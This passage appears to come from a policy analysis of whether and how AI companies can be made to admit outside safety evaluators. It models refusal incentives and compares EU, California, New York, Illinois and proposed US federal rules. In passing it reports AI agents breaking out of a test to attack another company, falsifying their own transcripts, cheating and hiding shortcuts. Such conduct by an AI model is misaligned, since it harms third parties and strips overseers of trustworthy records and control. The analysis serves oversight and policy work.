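Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 5%, *h* is 1,000 and *a* is 20. The company then expects to lose 50 and gain 20 by admitting the evaluators, so it refuses. A penalty of 40 for refusing reverses the decision, because 20 + 40 is more than 50.

Better tests raise *d*, which makes refusing more tempting. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, the fault would show up in one run in 1,000, and the evaluators can do 150 runs a day. If the fault exists, they have a 53% chance of seeing it in five days, so *d* is about 5%. In 20 days they have a 95% chance, so *d* is 9.5% and the expected cost of admitting them rises to 95. The penalty of 40 would be enough to get them admitted for five days but not for 20. If a government pays for better tests without also raising the penalty, it may therefore get fewer of them.

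The company also knows more about its model than the regulator does. If its staff have seen the fault in their logs, a five-day test has a 53% chance of halting the company, and only a penalty above 510 would persuade it to admit evaluators. A company whose staff have searched hard and found nothing might put *d* at 1% and admit evaluators without any penalty. A moderate fine would therefore work best on the companies with the least reason to expect a fault.

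### Restricting access without refusing it

Outright refusal attracts attention, as it did when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. A company that wants a smaller *d* has quieter options:

- It can allow less time. In the example above, cutting the test from 20 days to five nearly halves the chance of a discovery.
- It can supply an older checkpoint, saved before the stage of training that caused the trouble.
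- It can agree only to narrow questions. METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 covered the speed of AI research and left out alignment.
- It can choose friendlier evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors.
- It can redact more, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence on research speed.

A regulator would struggle to prove bad faith, because a company can give a respectable reason for each of these restrictions. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluations take up staff time and can disrupt a release schedule. They also list reputational damage among the risks of deeper access, since concerning behaviour might become public. Companies therefore have some reason to restrict evaluators even when they don't risk a halt.

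Other industries have dealt with many of the security objections. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for sensitive documents, and a staff member who handles the evaluators' requests. A regulator could reasonably be sceptical of a company that cited security but had tried none of these.

### Reasons to let evaluators in anyway

Evaluators can also be valuable to a company. They may find a fault while it is still cheap to repair, and a favourable report can reassure customers and investors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and that they clarify how insurance covers AI risks. These measures would encourage access by raising *a* instead of *r*, and they might meet less resistance than fines. But a company that already knew about a serious fault would probably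 still rather lose a contract than grant access.

The fault may also come out without the evaluators. If there is a 70% chance that it would surface later and cause the same halt, admitting evaluators adds only

0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15

to the company's expected costs. That is less than the benefit of 20, so the company would open up without any penalty. Independent tests of public models and investigations by victims such as Hugging Face therefore make companies more willing to give access, even when those outsiders never enter a company themselves.

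Companies sometimes accept a pause they control. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI chose how much work to stop and for how long, which an automatic rule would not allow.

OpenAI also asked California that month to strengthen the state's AI safety law, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company may well prefer a rule that also binds its rivals over making a voluntary promise alone.

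### What the laws require

None of the laws in the table halts training automatically when outsiders find misalignment.

| Law | Status | Who may enter | What they may see | Penalty for refusing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, or experts appointed by the European Commission | The model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
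| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Only what the company must publish or report | None, because the company has no duty to admit anyone |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Nobody, after lawmakers dropped an audit requirement | Only what the company must publish or report | None for refusing an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor hired by the company | Whatever is reasonably necessary to check the company against its own safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
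| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the US Congress | A licensed verifier hired by the company | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day |

### Europe's power to enter

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match the lowest of these standards to AL1, their black-box level, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. A company that wanted to admit evaluators but learn as little as possible would therefore have a reason to describe its new model as minor or low-risk.

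The AI Act itself goes further, by allowing the Commission to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Evidence from a university laboratory could in principle prompt such an alert and lead to an inspection that the company cannot refuse without risking a fine.

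Access can include source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. More detailed rules on the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft also covered model weights and the computers that host the model.

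Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to give it access to a model or for supplying incomplete or misleading information, according to ComplianceHub. The second provision matters because a company that can no longer refuse access might instead hand over a misleading selection of records. The maximum fine rises with turnover, so a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion would risk up to €1.5 billion.

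How much misalignment evidence this produces will depend on whether the AI Office uses its powers. The European Commission has described technical discussions with companies as the office's "first tool of choice", and expected them to continue after August much as before. These discussions are a sensible way to resolve misunderstandings, but a company that had seen something alarming in its logs could discuss its safety procedures cooperatively without mentioning it.

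The power is also limited to the Commission and the experts it appoints. It gives METR, Apollo and academic researchers no right of access, though the Commission could appoint people with similar skills. After an evaluation, officials would still have to decide what to require of the company.

### California's reporting duties

SB 53 relies on disclosure. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to describe in it how they approach the use of outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. On a plain reading, a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none were involved.

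A company that promises outside tests in its framework is bound by that promise, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise very little.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties that covers unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty to report assessments gives companies an incentive to skip them or do them badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. A halt rule would make that incentive much stronger.

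The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said that the Hugging Face breach, in which agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

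The definition explains why. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, or damage above $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions that must all hold:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
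3. The way it did so demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

They thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the first, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the third the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

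The case for a report became stronger after the hearing, when the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts. This bears directly on the first condition, although OpenAI gives a different account of the tampering. The third condition is still doubtful. When the state judged whether OpenAI had to report, the most relevant evidence was not yet public, and it came from an investigation that OpenAI could have refused.

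A compulsory report would have told the public little, and far less than OpenAI's voluntary report did. It has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Public records law does not apply to these reports, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymous.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, so Hugging Face or an academic could use it. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

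### What whistleblowers may disclose

When evaluators cannot enter, staff may still bring evidence to a regulator. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a covered employee who discloses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees.

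The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the reward settings and notices an accidental penalty on a model's reasoning might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report that the company had broken the law.

The danger must also be catastrophic, which again means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Early evidence of misalignment will rarely show a danger that large. A small training run that taught a model to hide its shortcuts matters to investigators but endangers nobody by itself.

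Finally, the employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators are not on this list, so the section would not protect an OpenAI researcher who gave METR useful advice in an ordinary conversation. Staff may now avoid such conversations after the October dismissals. A legislature could fix this fairly easily by adding licensed evaluators to the list and protecting any disclosure relevant to their assignment.

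Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with its directors every quarter. This could help a board that wants to know about problems. Under a halt trigger, though, the directors would have to decide whether to pursue a report that could set their company's training back by months.

### New York and Illinois

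New York's RAISE Act defines critical safety incidents the same way California's law does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so it has the same gap. The bill originally required outside audits, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

Illinois kept its audit requirement in the AI safety law its governor signed in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as the first in any American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. From 2028, an auditor will check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes and anything else the auditor reasonably needs.

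Such an auditor could find that a company had skipped a promised alignment test. If the company had never promised one, the auditor would probably not treat its absence as a failure. The state also may not see everything the auditor finds, because the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). A halt trigger that depended on these audits would need to grant that right, because the state could not act on a passage the company had removed.

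### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is a US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

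The bill would apply its strictest rules to companies that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess risks from both the company's internal use of models and its released models. It would receive timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and its report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see.

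Several clauses address problems that evaluators have had under voluntary agreements. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the government's copy. The company could redact the public version, but officials could review a redaction that looked too broad. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That should discourage lenient verdicts, although the company would still choose its own licensed verifier.

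The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have to report it within 72 hours. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, though the bill does not define loss of control.

Under the bill, a verifier that determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The referral would not halt the model automatically, but the Secretary could choose to suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Anyone who violated an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

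These orders are for emergencies, and most of the misalignment evidence so far would not justify one. A verifier who found that a model often cheated and sometimes falsified its transcripts could recommend changes and report the problem. But the Secretary could suspend training on that evidence only if it pointed to a present or impending risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

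The fine for refusing access may also be too small. A company that spends $10 billion over three years, or about $9 million a day, would lose about $820 million if a 90-day halt wasted all its spending during that period. Refusing the verifier for 90 days would cost at most $90 million in fines for a single continuing violation. If the verifier has a 5% chance of finding something that triggers a halt, the expected cost of admitting it is about $41 million, so the fine is large enough. At 50%, the expected cost is about $410 million, and the company would do better to refuse. A company ten times as large would refuse even at 5%. The bill's other remedy is probably stronger, since the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply.

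The bill has no section on whistleblowers, although an earlier draft from June, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included protections for them. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's whistleblower protections might survive, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects on which the bill would block state rules.

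For now, federal testing before release is voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials told companies to submit models nearly ready to launch, not early checkpoints. The company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to a model during the government's review. This may be good for security, but it means that a company has to accept something like a short halt to take part. Voluntary testing works better when taking part burdens a company less than staying out does.

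### Treating refusal as a trigger

A law could require any company that turned away a qualified evaluator to stop training until it admitted one. In the model above, the penalty for refusing, *r*, would then equal the cost of a halt, *h*. Since *d* cannot exceed 100%, *a* + *h* is always greater than *dh*, so refusing is never the better choice for the company. This holds even for a company that knows about a serious fault and would still refuse if the penalty were only a moderate fine.

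The rule would also be easier to apply than one based on misalignment, because a regulator would only have to establish whether the evaluator had received the required access. It would not have to decide what a model intended or whether retraining had fixed the cause. The company could end the halt by providing the access.

A halt rule would force some honest companies to stop. Suppose that 10% of companies have a serious fault and 80% of those refuse testing, while 10% of the others refuse out of concern for trade secrets. Just over half of the refusals would come from companies with no serious fault. That would be unacceptable if the halt were a punishment, but it is easier to defend as a temporary measure that a company can end by accepting a secure test.

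A company can also have a good reason to reject a particular evaluator, such as the weak security of the UK institute's tests in July. The law should let a company object to one evaluator and choose another from an official list, and should provide for a quick decision if the company objects to them all. Otherwise a careless or hostile evaluator could stop a company's work by asking for something unreasonable.

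The harder problem is that companies would switch from refusing evaluators to restricting them. A company that admitted an evaluator for two days, with an old checkpoint and no access to staff, would not have refused. The law would need to specify the minimum:

- the length of the test;
- the final checkpoint, and a version without safeguards;
- raw chains of thought;
- reward settings and a list of training runs;
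- private conversations with staff.

The FRONTIER Act's requirement that verifiers describe any limits on their access would be a useful starting point. If an evaluator reported that the company had withheld something on the minimum list, the company could face a short deadline to supply it or win an appeal, and training would stop if it did neither. But an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill for its next assignment may hesitate to file such a report. The regulator should therefore appoint the evaluator, as the European Commission can, and the company should not be able to dismiss it.

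Even this rule could not force a company to hand over records it never made. The FRONTIER Act would make companies keep assessment reports and the material behind them for five years, but it does not expressly require them to keep transcripts, reward settings or records of abandoned runs. A refusal trigger would need a separate duty to keep these materials, with the same penalty for failing to keep them.

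Congress could build on the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would prohibit a large developer from developing or operating a leading model unless it had filed a current disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. Lawmakers could also require a statement from the evaluator that it had received the minimum access. They would have to raise the penalty too, because the bill would fine a company only $10,000 a day for training without a valid statement.
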